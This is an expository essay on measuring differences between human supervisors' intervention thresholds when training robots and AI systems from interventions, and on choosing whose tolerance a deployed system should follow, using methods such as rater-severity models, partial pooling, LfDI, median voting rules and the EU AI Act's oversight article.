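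High severity can correspond to either a strict or a lenient supervisor. A severe examiner is like a strict supervisor because they give low marks for quality, but a model with high severity in the hate speech study flags fewer comments, which makes it closer to a lenient supervisor.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026), Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied these models to human ratings of the kind developers use to train and test AI. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study in which 15 raters scored text summaries from 19 sources, including people, several language models and a simple rule that copied the article's first three sentences. A model called T5 had the highest average rating of the language models. After the researchers adjusted for the raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than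 both T5 and the summaries written by people.

The new ranking is tentative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint model that included the source. Each model has its own arbitrary zero, so comparing the results requires assuming how the zeros line up. Most raters had also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which limits how much an unlucky assignment of lenient raters could have distorted the original averages. The researchers describe their analysis as a proof of concept. It shows that the correction can change which system looks best, but it doesn't establish that the corrected order is right.

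Other methods score annotators for reliability instead of strictness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true preference is known or inferred, and averages the rates of correct labels into one score. *RE-PO* (2025) gives less weight to annotators whose choices are inconsistent with the preferences the language model is learning. Both methods deal with choices between answers, where there may be no threshold to estimate. If applied to interventions, they could treat strict supervisors as careless.

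Suppose most of the team stops half of the clips and lets the other half pass. A strict supervisor stops all the clips in the first half and, quite consistently, half of those in the second. A careless supervisor disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the clips in each half. If the majority counts as correct, the strict supervisor is right on 100% of the first half and 50% of the second, and the careless one is right on 75% of each, so both have an average reliability of 75%. This average discards the direction of their errors, which would distinguish them. Giving both less weight would remove useful information about mild faults, which only the strict supervisor stops.

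### Supervisors with few interventions

A new supervisor may have watched only a handful of clips. Estimating that person's threshold separately gives a very uncertain answer, while using the team average ignores what they did. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × team average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ is the standard deviation of thresholds across the team, and V is the squared standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose the team average is 1, τ is 1, and two supervisors' own estimates are both 3. The experienced supervisor's estimate has a standard error of 0.5, so ω is 0.8 and the combined estimate is 2.6. The new supervisor's estimate has a standard error of 1, so ω is 0.5 and the combined estimate is 2.

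This simple formula can't handle a supervisor who has never stepped in, because the threshold estimated from their data alone is infinite. A full statistical model treats the thresholds as draws from a normal distribution and fits all the parameters together, so the supervisor can stay in the dataset with a high but finite threshold. With τ = 1, if a supervisor never steps in during ten clips on which an average supervisor would step in half the time, their most probable threshold is 1.6 above the average. After 100 such clips, it is 3.4 above.

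In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested partial pooling on 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model gave each answer one score, which Raj converted into a prediction for each person using that person's baseline and slope.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Same baseline and slope for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each person | 23.73 | 7.02% |
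| Partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing for personal differences, and partial pooling added a little more. Personal baselines contributed more than personal slopes. This suggests that a company should begin with a threshold for each supervisor and add personal sensitivity only if it has enough data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar point about automated judges. The slope is almost impossible to estimate from five human-scored examples for a marking guide unless data from other guides constrain it.

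Raj also checked whether demographic information could replace the personal fits. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was reliably associated with people's baselines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. So a company probably can't skip the clips and guess a supervisor's threshold from their background.

Correcting a person's baseline and slope doesn't change which of two answers that person is predicted to prefer, as long as the slope is positive, and the accuracy of these predictions stayed at 68.3%. Similarly, estimating a supervisor's threshold won't change the order in which that supervisor ranks clips. These estimates matter when a training method combines data from different people, or uses the size of a cost as well as the order. Partial pooling didn't always help, and in a test on another dataset it made predictions worse for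 two of three reward models from one family.

### Learning costs from delayed interventions

A company that already has a log may be unable to show everyone the same clips. Zhu and colleagues developed Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI) for such data. The expert reports how late each intervention came, and LfDI uses the answers to infer which stretches of driving were worse.

The expert chooses one of four labels:

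1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate action.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert took over too late to save it.

Zhu and colleagues treat the label as the expert's threshold at that moment. If a stretch triggered an intervention, its cost must have been above the threshold then in force; otherwise, its cost was at or below that threshold. A stretch that triggered an intervention at one threshold is therefore worse than a stretch that passed at the same or a lower threshold.

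For example, a stretch that triggered an intervention at level 3 is worse than one that passed at level 2. But if one stretch triggered an intervention at level 1 and another passed at level 3, either could be worse, because the first has a cost above 1 and the second has a cost of at most 3.

LfDI then trains a neural network to give every action a cost. It adds up the costs over each stretch and uses the same formula that RLHF uses for two answers to convert the difference between two totals into the chance that one stretch is worse. Training adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons probable. Comparisons alone leave the costs poorly constrained, so LfDI adds a second training goal. It makes random changes to the expert's actions and trains the network to assign each changed action a cost equal to the size of the change. The driving policy then learns to copy the expert where expert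 actions are available and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including where nobody intervened.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on three simulated driving tasks with human experts. A run counted as failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. They used HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, for comparison.

| Task | LfDI | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, failed runs | 34% | 85% |
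| Motorway, distance travelled | 928 | 510 |
| Roundabout, failed runs | 24% | 36% |
| Roundabout, tasks completed | 72% | 61% |
| Intersection, failed runs | 40% | 45% |
| Intersection, tasks completed | 51% | 52% |

The motorway result is by far the clearest, and it is based on the most data, with more than 2,200 interventions. At the intersection, the difference in failures was only slightly larger than the variation in each method's results. The researchers suggest that other cars often blocked the road there, which limited how many tasks any method could complete.

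In tests of LfDI variants on the motorway task, using the experts' own delay ratings cut failures from 58% to 34%. LfDI also used runs that nobody supervised, automatically giving crashes the label 4. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%, so the extra data explain part of LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger, but not most of it.

Both training goals were necessary. Training on comparisons alone led to failure in 99% of runs, and training on artificial changes to expert actions alone led to failure in 84%. The artificial changes set the scale of the costs but, like AIM's cut-off, they measure distance from the expert's action instead of harm, so the comparisons have to show which actions are more dangerous.

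The labels are the main weakness for a team of supervisors, because they are self-reported. A stretch without an intervention is especially hard to label, since no takeover shows where the expert's limit was. The four descriptions refer to visible events, which should help people agree, but experts can still judge "minor" and "significant" by their own standards.

Suppose A stops a stretch with a cost of 0.8, and B lets one with a cost of 1.6 pass. Both say they step in at significant mistakes, so both stretches get the label 2. The rule then ranks A's stretch as worse, although its cost is half that of B's. Using LfDI to compare stretches from different people therefore requires a common scale.

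Replay clips might provide that scale. If A's threshold on the clips is 0 and B's is 2, the same rule correctly makes no comparison between these two stretches. It does make a comparison when B stops one stretch and A lets another pass, because the one B stopped must be worse. Thresholds from clips would describe each person's usual tolerance, and the four labels could still identify occasions when someone reacted unusually late. No one appears to have tested this combination. It would also have to allow for noise, since people sometimes stop a stretch below their threshold or let one above it pass.

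### Recovering known thresholds

Before fitting real data, the company should simulate supervisors with thresholds it has chosen, watching clips on the planned schedule, and check whether the analysis recovers those thresholds. Peng and colleagues did this for the Rasch model with up to 2,500 people and 3,000 questions. They repeated each test 50 times and found larger errors when people answered fewer questions.

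The six-supervisor plan uses 12 common clips and two viewings, and assumes noise of 0.5. Under these conditions, most estimates should fall within about 0.4 of the true threshold if the clips' costs are known. They will be less accurate if the costs must be estimated too. Peng and colleagues also note that with a fixed number of people, maximum likelihood can remain biased however many questions they answer. Simulation shows how large this bias is for a team of six.

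The company should then make some simulated supervisors break the model's assumptions. One could react a second late, and another could care only about speed. If the analysis still shows a good fit and precise thresholds for them, its tests are too weak to detect the same problems in real people. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about AI benchmarks, whose data often differ from the human test results that statisticians designed item response models to analyze.

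### Predicting new responses

A model that fits past responses may still predict new ones badly. In the worked example, the company could test this by showing clip 3 to A twenty times. The Rasch model predicts about 19 interventions, while applying B's raw rate of 73% would give about 15. If A stepped in only 14 times, either A and B disagree about clip 3 or something has changed since the first clips.

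To test predictions for a new supervisor, the company can estimate the clips' costs without one supervisor's data. It then estimates that supervisor's threshold from their responses to half of their clips and predicts their responses to the other half. Repeating this for every supervisor shows whether the costs also apply to people whose data weren't used to estimate them. The predictions should be more accurate than those of a model that gives everyone the same threshold, and supervisors should intervene in about 70% of the showings where the predicted chance of an intervention is 70%.

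*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) checks whether the estimated differences between text summaries are large compared with their uncertainty. If the clips' estimated costs fail the same check, the company doesn't have a reliable scale, even if its average predictions look accurate.

### Retraining with different supervisors

Good estimates should also make the trained policy depend less on who supervised it. To test this, the company could train one policy on data from its stricter supervisors and another on data from its more lenient ones, correcting both for the supervisors' thresholds and aiming for the same tolerance. In the corridor example, changing who supplied most of the data moved the robot from a 10 cm gap to a 40 cm gap. If the correction works, the two gaps should be much closer to each other.

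Each policy needs several training runs, because results can vary between runs even on identical data. Some difference between policies may remain even with perfect estimates, since lenient supervisors provide little information about mild faults. A more elaborate formula would not remove that difference, so the company would need to collect more supervisor responses to those faults.

This test could show whether personal thresholds improve a method such as MILE. A company could replace the single constant c that Korkmaz and Bıyık set by hand with a different c for each supervisor, based on the clips, after converting the thresholds to MILE's scale. It would still have to set one person's value by hand, because it can estimate only the differences between supervisors' thresholds from the clips.

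### Telling a better policy from relaxed supervisors

Suppose A steps in on 50% of live runs in January and 27% in March, after an update to the policy. The log-odds of A stepping in have fallen by 1. The robot's behaviour may have improved by 1, or A's threshold may have risen by 1. We can't tell which from the live runs, because adding the same constant to every cost and threshold leaves the probability of stepping in unchanged.

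The replay clips can, because their costs stay the same. In January, A stopped clip 1 on 73% of showings.

| A's rate for clip 1 in March | Change in A's threshold | Change in the cost of live runs |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | None | Fell by 1 |
| 62% | Rose by 0.5 | Fell by 0.5 |
| 50% | Rose by 1 | None |
| 27% | Rose by 2 | Rose by 1 |

In the last case the policy is worse, even though A intervenes only about half as often. The table treats all live runs under one policy as equally costly. With real runs, the company would fit the January and March data together and keep the common clips' costs fixed, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with the human scores for their comments.

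Researchers who study raters treat such changes as a normal hazard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises monitoring raters because their severity can drift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption that raters' severity and consistency don't depend on the order in which they rate things. Raters can also change within a working session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions may alter a rater's state and distort the labels used to train language models.

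The check could still fail if A has come to trust the new policy in particular. A might let the new policy's mistakes pass in live runs but judge clip 1, which came from an older policy, as strictly as before. The table would then show an improvement in the policy when only A's trust had changed. To guard against this, the company should record unsupervised runs of both policies, mix the clips and show them to the team without saying which policy produced each one. If the March policy is better, supervisors judging both sets of clips on the same day, with the same thresholds, should stop fewer of its clips.

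## Choosing the tolerance the system will have

A company can use replay clips to learn which supervisors are stricter and which behaviour is worse. But it can learn only the differences between supervisors' thresholds from this data, so someone has to choose how much error the system should allow.

Whoever sets the system's threshold can watch the common clips in order of estimated cost and mark the mildest one they wouldn't accept from the finished system, without having to choose a number. If they accept the clip with a cost of 1 and reject the next, with a cost of 1.25, the threshold lies between the two. The company can then apply that threshold to every supervisor's data. Deciding whose judgement should set the threshold is harder.

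### Each user's own threshold

When a system works for one person and its mistakes affect nobody else, it makes sense to follow that person's limit on error. Many such limits are matters of taste, which only that person can decide. For example, users of the web agent studied by Guo and colleagues often left out details such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted, and only realised this when the agent went against their preference.

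Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, developed a way for household robots to learn a user's preferences. The user interrupts the robot when it makes a mistake, and the robot learns a feature that explains what went wrong and uses it to adjust its policy. In an experiment with 48 people, the robot performed better with these features than without them, and people rated it better on workload, usability and trust.

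*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design for the method, from before the main studies were run, and shows how it could account for personal thresholds. If someone stops the robot close to an obstacle, the robot can learn that distance matters, and the moment of the interruption indicates what distance that person considers safe. The design assumes that two people who interrupt in the same situation have the same reason, but that people with different preferences interrupt in different situations. The robot therefore learns about personal differences mainly from when people interrupt, which also depends on their reaction speed and attention, so it could end up behaving the same way for a slow user as for a tolerant one.

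The pilot study for that design had 13 participants, and many didn't interrupt until the robot had failed irrecoverably, for example by sweeping broken glass onto the floor. Few people would want a robot to treat such failures as the limit of what they tolerate. The researchers planned to add a warning button that doesn't stop the robot, so people could signal a problem earlier.

Guo and colleagues built a separate predictor for each of three groups of web agent users. Each predictor worked best on its own group, except the one for takeover users, who had intervened only 11 times. A system that follows each person's threshold needs enough interventions from that person to estimate it, and lenient users take longer to provide them.

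Guo and colleagues then built these predictors into a browser agent that asks for input only when it expects the user to intervene. Its average rating from 16 people was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. This is weak evidence for personalisation, because only four of them had used both agents and nobody tried a version with a single predictor for everyone. The researchers combined the four people's ratings with those of the 12 newcomers after finding no significant difference between the groups, but a test with only four people in one group could easily miss a large difference.

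Giving the system its user's tolerance is harder to defend when someone else gets hurt. The corridor robot's three supervisors step in when it leaves a gap of less than 8, 15 and 30 cm, respectively. If the supervisor with the 8 cm threshold owned the robot, the owner would save a few seconds on each trip, while the near misses would happen to the people it passed.

One option is to let users be stricter than a common minimum but never more lenient. With a minimum of 20 cm, the first two supervisors' robots would leave 20 cm, and the third's would leave 30 cm. In terms of the shared cost, the system uses the lower of the user's threshold and the common one. This works well if strictness delays only the user. In a hospital corridor, a robot that waits for a very wide gap could hold up everyone behind it, so the company might also need to set a maximum there.

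### The strictest supervisor

A company can make up for a needless stop the next day, but it can't undo a crushed hand. Where such injuries are possible, it might train the system to avoid anything that any supervisor would have stopped, since one person may notice a hazard that the others miss.

Suppose three supervisors each notice a hidden danger 60% of the time and mistakenly stop harmless behaviour 10% of the time, independently of one another.

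| Rule | Dangers stopped | Harmless behaviour stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone objects | 94% | 27% |
| Stop if at least two object | 65% | 3% |

If one behaviour in a hundred is dangerous, stopping whenever anyone objects is the better rule as long as an accident is more than about 84 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio is plausible if the accident would crush someone's hand, but not if it would only damage a plastic jar.

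The drawback is that one person can halt useful work, which becomes more likely as the team grows. Suppose people's limits for the corridor robot follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm. On average, the strictest member will want 25 cm in a team of three, 29 cm in a team of ten and 35 cm in a team of a hundred. The robot would get slower as the company hired more supervisors, even if nobody's limit changed.

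Errors in the estimates add to the problem. If six supervisors had the same threshold and each estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the lowest estimate, which the company would follow, would be about 0.4 too low on average because of measurement error alone.

A company can keep most of the protection by limiting the rule to irreversible harm and treating a single objection as a reason to pause and investigate. The behaviour stays banned during the investigation, and the ban becomes permanent only if a second person agrees with the objection or the evidence supports it. This is slower than a simple veto, but it gives the objector a chance to explain what the others missed.

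### The average and the median

Suppose the company asks each supervisor of the corridor robot what gap they prefer, and they answer 8, 15 and 30 cm. The average is 17.7 cm and the median, or middle answer, is 15 cm.

The average takes account of how far apart the answers are. It is also more precise than the median if everyone is honest and their answers differ only by random error around one correct value. With normally distributed errors and a large team, the average of 64 answers is about as precise as the median of 100.

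But an average rewards exaggeration. Here is what happens if the strictest supervisor, who really wants 30 cm, gives other answers:

| Strictest supervisor's answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 17.7 cm | 15 cm |
| 67 cm | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| 90 cm | 37.7 cm | 15 cm |

This supervisor gets exactly the gap they want by claiming 67 cm. They could get the same result without stating a false number by stopping every pass closer than 67 cm and letting the company estimate their threshold from the log.

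Supervisors have no reason to exaggerate under the median rule if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has one favourite gap and likes other gaps less as they move away from it in either direction. This assumption is reasonable here, since a supervisor who prefers 15 cm might worry about safety below that and resent the delay above it. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with introducing single-peaked preferences in 1948 and showing that nobody gains by misreporting their favourite under the median rule.

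The strictest supervisor would like to raise the median, but an answer above 15 cm leaves it unchanged and one below 15 cm lowers it. The most lenient supervisor would like to lower the median but can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Black also showed that the median beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. For example, the supervisors who favour 8 and 15 cm would choose 15 cm over 20 cm, and those who favour 15 and 30 cm would choose it over 10 cm.

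Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the rules of this kind. He considered rules that ask people only for their favourite, treat everyone alike and never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. With single-peaked preferences, the only such rules that don't reward misreporting are the median and versions of it that add fixed votes, always fewer than the number of people. With three supervisors, the company can add two fixed votes:

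| Fixed votes | All votes in order (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 200 cm | 0, 8, 15, 30, 200 | 15 cm |
| 200 and 200 cm | 8, 15, 30, 200, 200 | 30 cm |
| 20 and 20 cm | 8, 15, 20, 20, 30 | 20 cm |

The first pair of votes cancels out, leaving the ordinary median. The second pair selects the strictest supervisor's gap. That supervisor has no reason to exaggerate, because they already get the gap they want. However, the rule doesn't protect against someone who honestly holds extreme views. The third pair makes 20 cm the default, and the robot departs from it only if all three supervisors want a wider gap or all three want a narrower one. A company could use this to combine an expert's recommendation with its team's opinions.

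Choosing the setting that best suits the least satisfied supervisor rewards exaggeration. If dissatisfaction grows with the distance from each supervisor's preferred setting, and those preferences range from 8 to 30 cm, the best compromise is the midpoint, 19 cm. The strictest supervisor, who prefers 30 cm, can move the compromise to 30 cm by claiming to prefer 52 cm.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for policies trained on several people's choices. The paper shows that one person who misreports can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In its example, that person overstates a preference about something nobody really cares about. The paper also proves that, with k people, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport may achieve no more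 than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is a third for three supervisors.

That result doesn't contradict Moulin's, because it allows for choices that don't lie along a single line. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that policies can vary each relevant feature independently. Their method estimates what each person values and takes the median for each feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. People may still gain by misreporting, but the limit on that gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons.

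Taking separate medians can go wrong when the right choice for one feature depends on another. Suppose the supervisors choose both a gap and a speed:

| Supervisor | Favourite gap | Favourite speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | Slow |
| B | 40 cm | Fast |
| C | 10 cm | Fast |

The median gap is 10 cm and the median speed is fast, which is what C wants. A accepts a narrow gap only at low speed, and B accepts high speed only with a wide gap, so both would stop the robot. The company could avoid this by taking the median of their thresholds on the shared cost, which combines speed and distance. This works only if the supervisors agree on how dangerous each combination is.

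The median also ignores expertise. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that the median can't give full weight to the most accurate person, so its errors may persist no matter how much feedback is collected. These papers show how people could gain by exaggerating, but not how often supervisors do it. In a small team with no sign of exaggeration, the average may be good enough.

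### The people who bear the harm

Supervisors often make decisions about risks to other people. A person walking past the corridor robot can get hurt but usually has no stop button, so their limit never appears in the log. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the people who provide feedback represent the population whose preferences the policy should follow, but the supervisors of a delivery robot probably don't represent the pedestrians it meets.

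The threshold, c/w, depends on whose weight for harm is used. Suppose the burden c is 1 and a stranger gives their own injury a weight of 1, so the threshold is 1. If a supervisor gives that injury a quarter of the weight, the supervisor's threshold is 4. Even the median threshold of a large team could be far too lenient if all the supervisors discount the harm in the same way.

The company could show the replay clips to people who use the corridor, including those a collision would hurt most, such as people with walking frames. This would be cheaper than giving everyone a stop button, and the company could do it before the robot goes into service.

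Bystanders are biased too. If they lose nothing when the robot stops, their burden c is zero and so is their threshold, which gives them reason to stop every pass that carries any risk. Supervisors and operators could fairly complain that such a robot would never deliver anything.

Showing bystanders how much delay safer behaviour causes would help. A clip of a 10 cm pass could include a note that leaving a 40 cm gap takes seven seconds longer, and that the robot is carrying medicine to a ward. Some people in a hospital corridor may be waiting for that medicine. Alternatively, the company could let bystanders decide how much weight to give the harm and the operator decide how much to give the delay, so that neither group decides about a loss that falls only on the other.

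### A standard from outside

Experts, the operator or a public authority could also set the tolerance. A written standard stays the same from one shift to the next, and people can read and challenge it before an accident. It also makes different companies' intervention counts easier to compare, as long as their drivers follow it.

An operator can derive such a standard from costs. In the robot arm example, breaking the glass jar counts as 10 units of harm. If the jar costs €20, one unit is worth €2. If a stop costs €2 in lost time, stopping is worthwhile when L is above 1, so the arm should stop for the glass jar (L = 2) but not for the plastic one (L = 0.5). If a stop costs €5, the threshold rises to 2.5 and the arm should carry on in both cases.

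The arithmetic is easy for jars, but an injury has no obvious price, and the operator may benefit from setting a low one. Experts may have fewer commercial interests but know less about the place where the robot works. Publishing a minimum safety standard and letting local supervisors tighten it when they see a reason to would partly address both problems.

The law is one possible source of a minimum. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override that output or halt the system in a safe state.

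Article 14 doesn't specify how bad the behaviour must be before someone steps in. It requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the people who design and use the system choose the threshold. Two companies could meet every requirement while one trains its supervisors to stop the system at L = 1 and the other at L = 2. The law may still affect thresholds indirectly, since a stop button within easy reach is easier to use.

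Its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, comes closest to setting a tolerance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Either can block it, so the more cautious one decides. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

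These requirements don't apply yet. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

For many robots, Article 14 won't apply directly even then. The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I that is exempt from most of the Act, and the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says that manufacturers should in principle not need two separate assessments, but that the requirements for high-risk AI will remain. A robot maker therefore has to choose a tolerance itself, and will probably still have to once the new rules apply,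 unless they are much more specific than Article 14.

### When tolerance is itself a preference

A supervisor may have a good reason for a low tolerance. One whose child uses the corridor has a personal stake in what the robot does. Another may think that a machine should never make a stranger step aside, even if nobody is in danger. Averaging the supervisors' thresholds and ignoring who held which would be reasonable if they differed only through random error around a shared level, rather than for reasons like these.

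The 2024 pilot by Hedlund-Botti and colleagues suggests that people can disagree about what counts as a failure. The researchers scripted runs in which the robot succeeded, failed outright, or finished the task in a way that some users might dislike. They expected outright failures to score 1–3 out of 10, but failures in putting away a bottle of bleach averaged 5.6, partly because some participants didn't mind collisions.

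The researchers planned to tell future participants that the robot should complete its tasks without colliding. This would probably make the ratings more consistent, but only because the researchers would have decided for participants whether collisions are acceptable. A company makes the same kind of decision when it instructs its supervisors. The pilot was small and its participants were mostly in their early twenties, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

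Strict supervisors may also know something that the others don't. Suppose the supervisor who wants 30 cm has noticed that the robot sometimes overestimates the gap by 10 cm. If the system uses the median limit of 15 cm, the real gap could be only 5 cm, and even the most lenient supervisor would stop the robot there. Once the other two supervisors learn of the fault, they add 10 cm to their limits. The three limits become 18, 25 and 30 cm, and the median rises to 25 cm.

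The company can test for this by asking strict supervisors for their reasons, sharing any facts they mention with the other supervisors, and showing the clips again. If the others become stricter, the difference came at least partly from knowledge. If a strict supervisor was mistaken about the fault, that supervisor should become less strict. To look for a personal stake, the company could vary who or what is at risk in otherwise similar clips. A difference that remains after both tests may reflect values, but it could also come from habit or from a reason the person can't put into words.

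Asking people for reasons gives them another way to influence the result, but a claim about a faulty sensor is easier to check than a claim to want a tolerance of 90 cm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly recommends defending against manipulation by collecting richer feedback than a simple choice and using models that represent differences between people.

### What to remove, keep and decide

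Some influences on a supervisor's threshold have nothing to do with how the finished system should behave. Reaction time is the clearest example, and others are awkward controls, distraction and a poor camera view. Supervisors' doubts about their own skill at recovering also count, as long as the trained system won't need them to take over. The company should remove the effects of these influences before anyone compares the thresholds or takes a median.

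Suppose a supervisor takes over when the shared cost L is 3 and rising by 1 per second. If they took one second to react, they decided to act when L was 2. Their burden of stepping in was 2, made up of 1 for lost time and 1 for the effort of walking to the stop button. They give harm a weight of 1, so their threshold was 2/1 = 2. A robot that corrects its own course doesn't need anyone to walk to a button, which leaves a threshold of 1. Without these corrections, the company would have taken a threshold of 3 from the log and tolerated three times as much shared cost.

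The company can't get this breakdown from the log alone. It could measure the effect of the controls by having the same people judge the same clips, first with the button within reach and then with it across the room. It could estimate the delay from cases in which L rose at different speeds. Neither correction will be exact, so it would be sensible to check whether the choice of tolerance changes when the assumed delay is half a second longer or shorter.

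The company should keep knowledge of real hazards but move it into the shared cost, where it affects every robot's behaviour, whoever is supervising. Trust in the robot's ability to recover belongs there too, because the company can measure how often the robot recovers in unsupervised runs. Users should keep their personal preferences where the consequences affect only them.

No correction will remove the remaining disagreement about how to weigh harm against time and how much each person's harm should count. The company should put the question to named people, tell them who gains and who loses from each option, and record their decision. Otherwise, the training penalty and the shift schedule will determine the system's tolerance by default.

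The options suit different situations, and the table suggests where to start.

| Is the harm reversible? | Who bears it? | Can behaviour differ by user? | Suggested tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only the user | Yes | The user's own threshold |
| Yes | The group of users | No | The median, or the average if exaggeration is unlikely |
| Yes | Other people | Yes | A minimum based on the views of those people, which users can tighten |
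| Yes | Other people | No | One level that weighs those people's harm against the cost of delay |
| No | Only the user | Yes | The user's own threshold, with an expert minimum and a confirmation before risky actions |
| No | The group of users | No | An expert minimum, with a pause whenever any user objects |
| No | Other people | Yes | An outside minimum, which users can tighten but not relax |
| No | Other people | No | An outside standard, with a pause whenever a supervisor or bystander objects |
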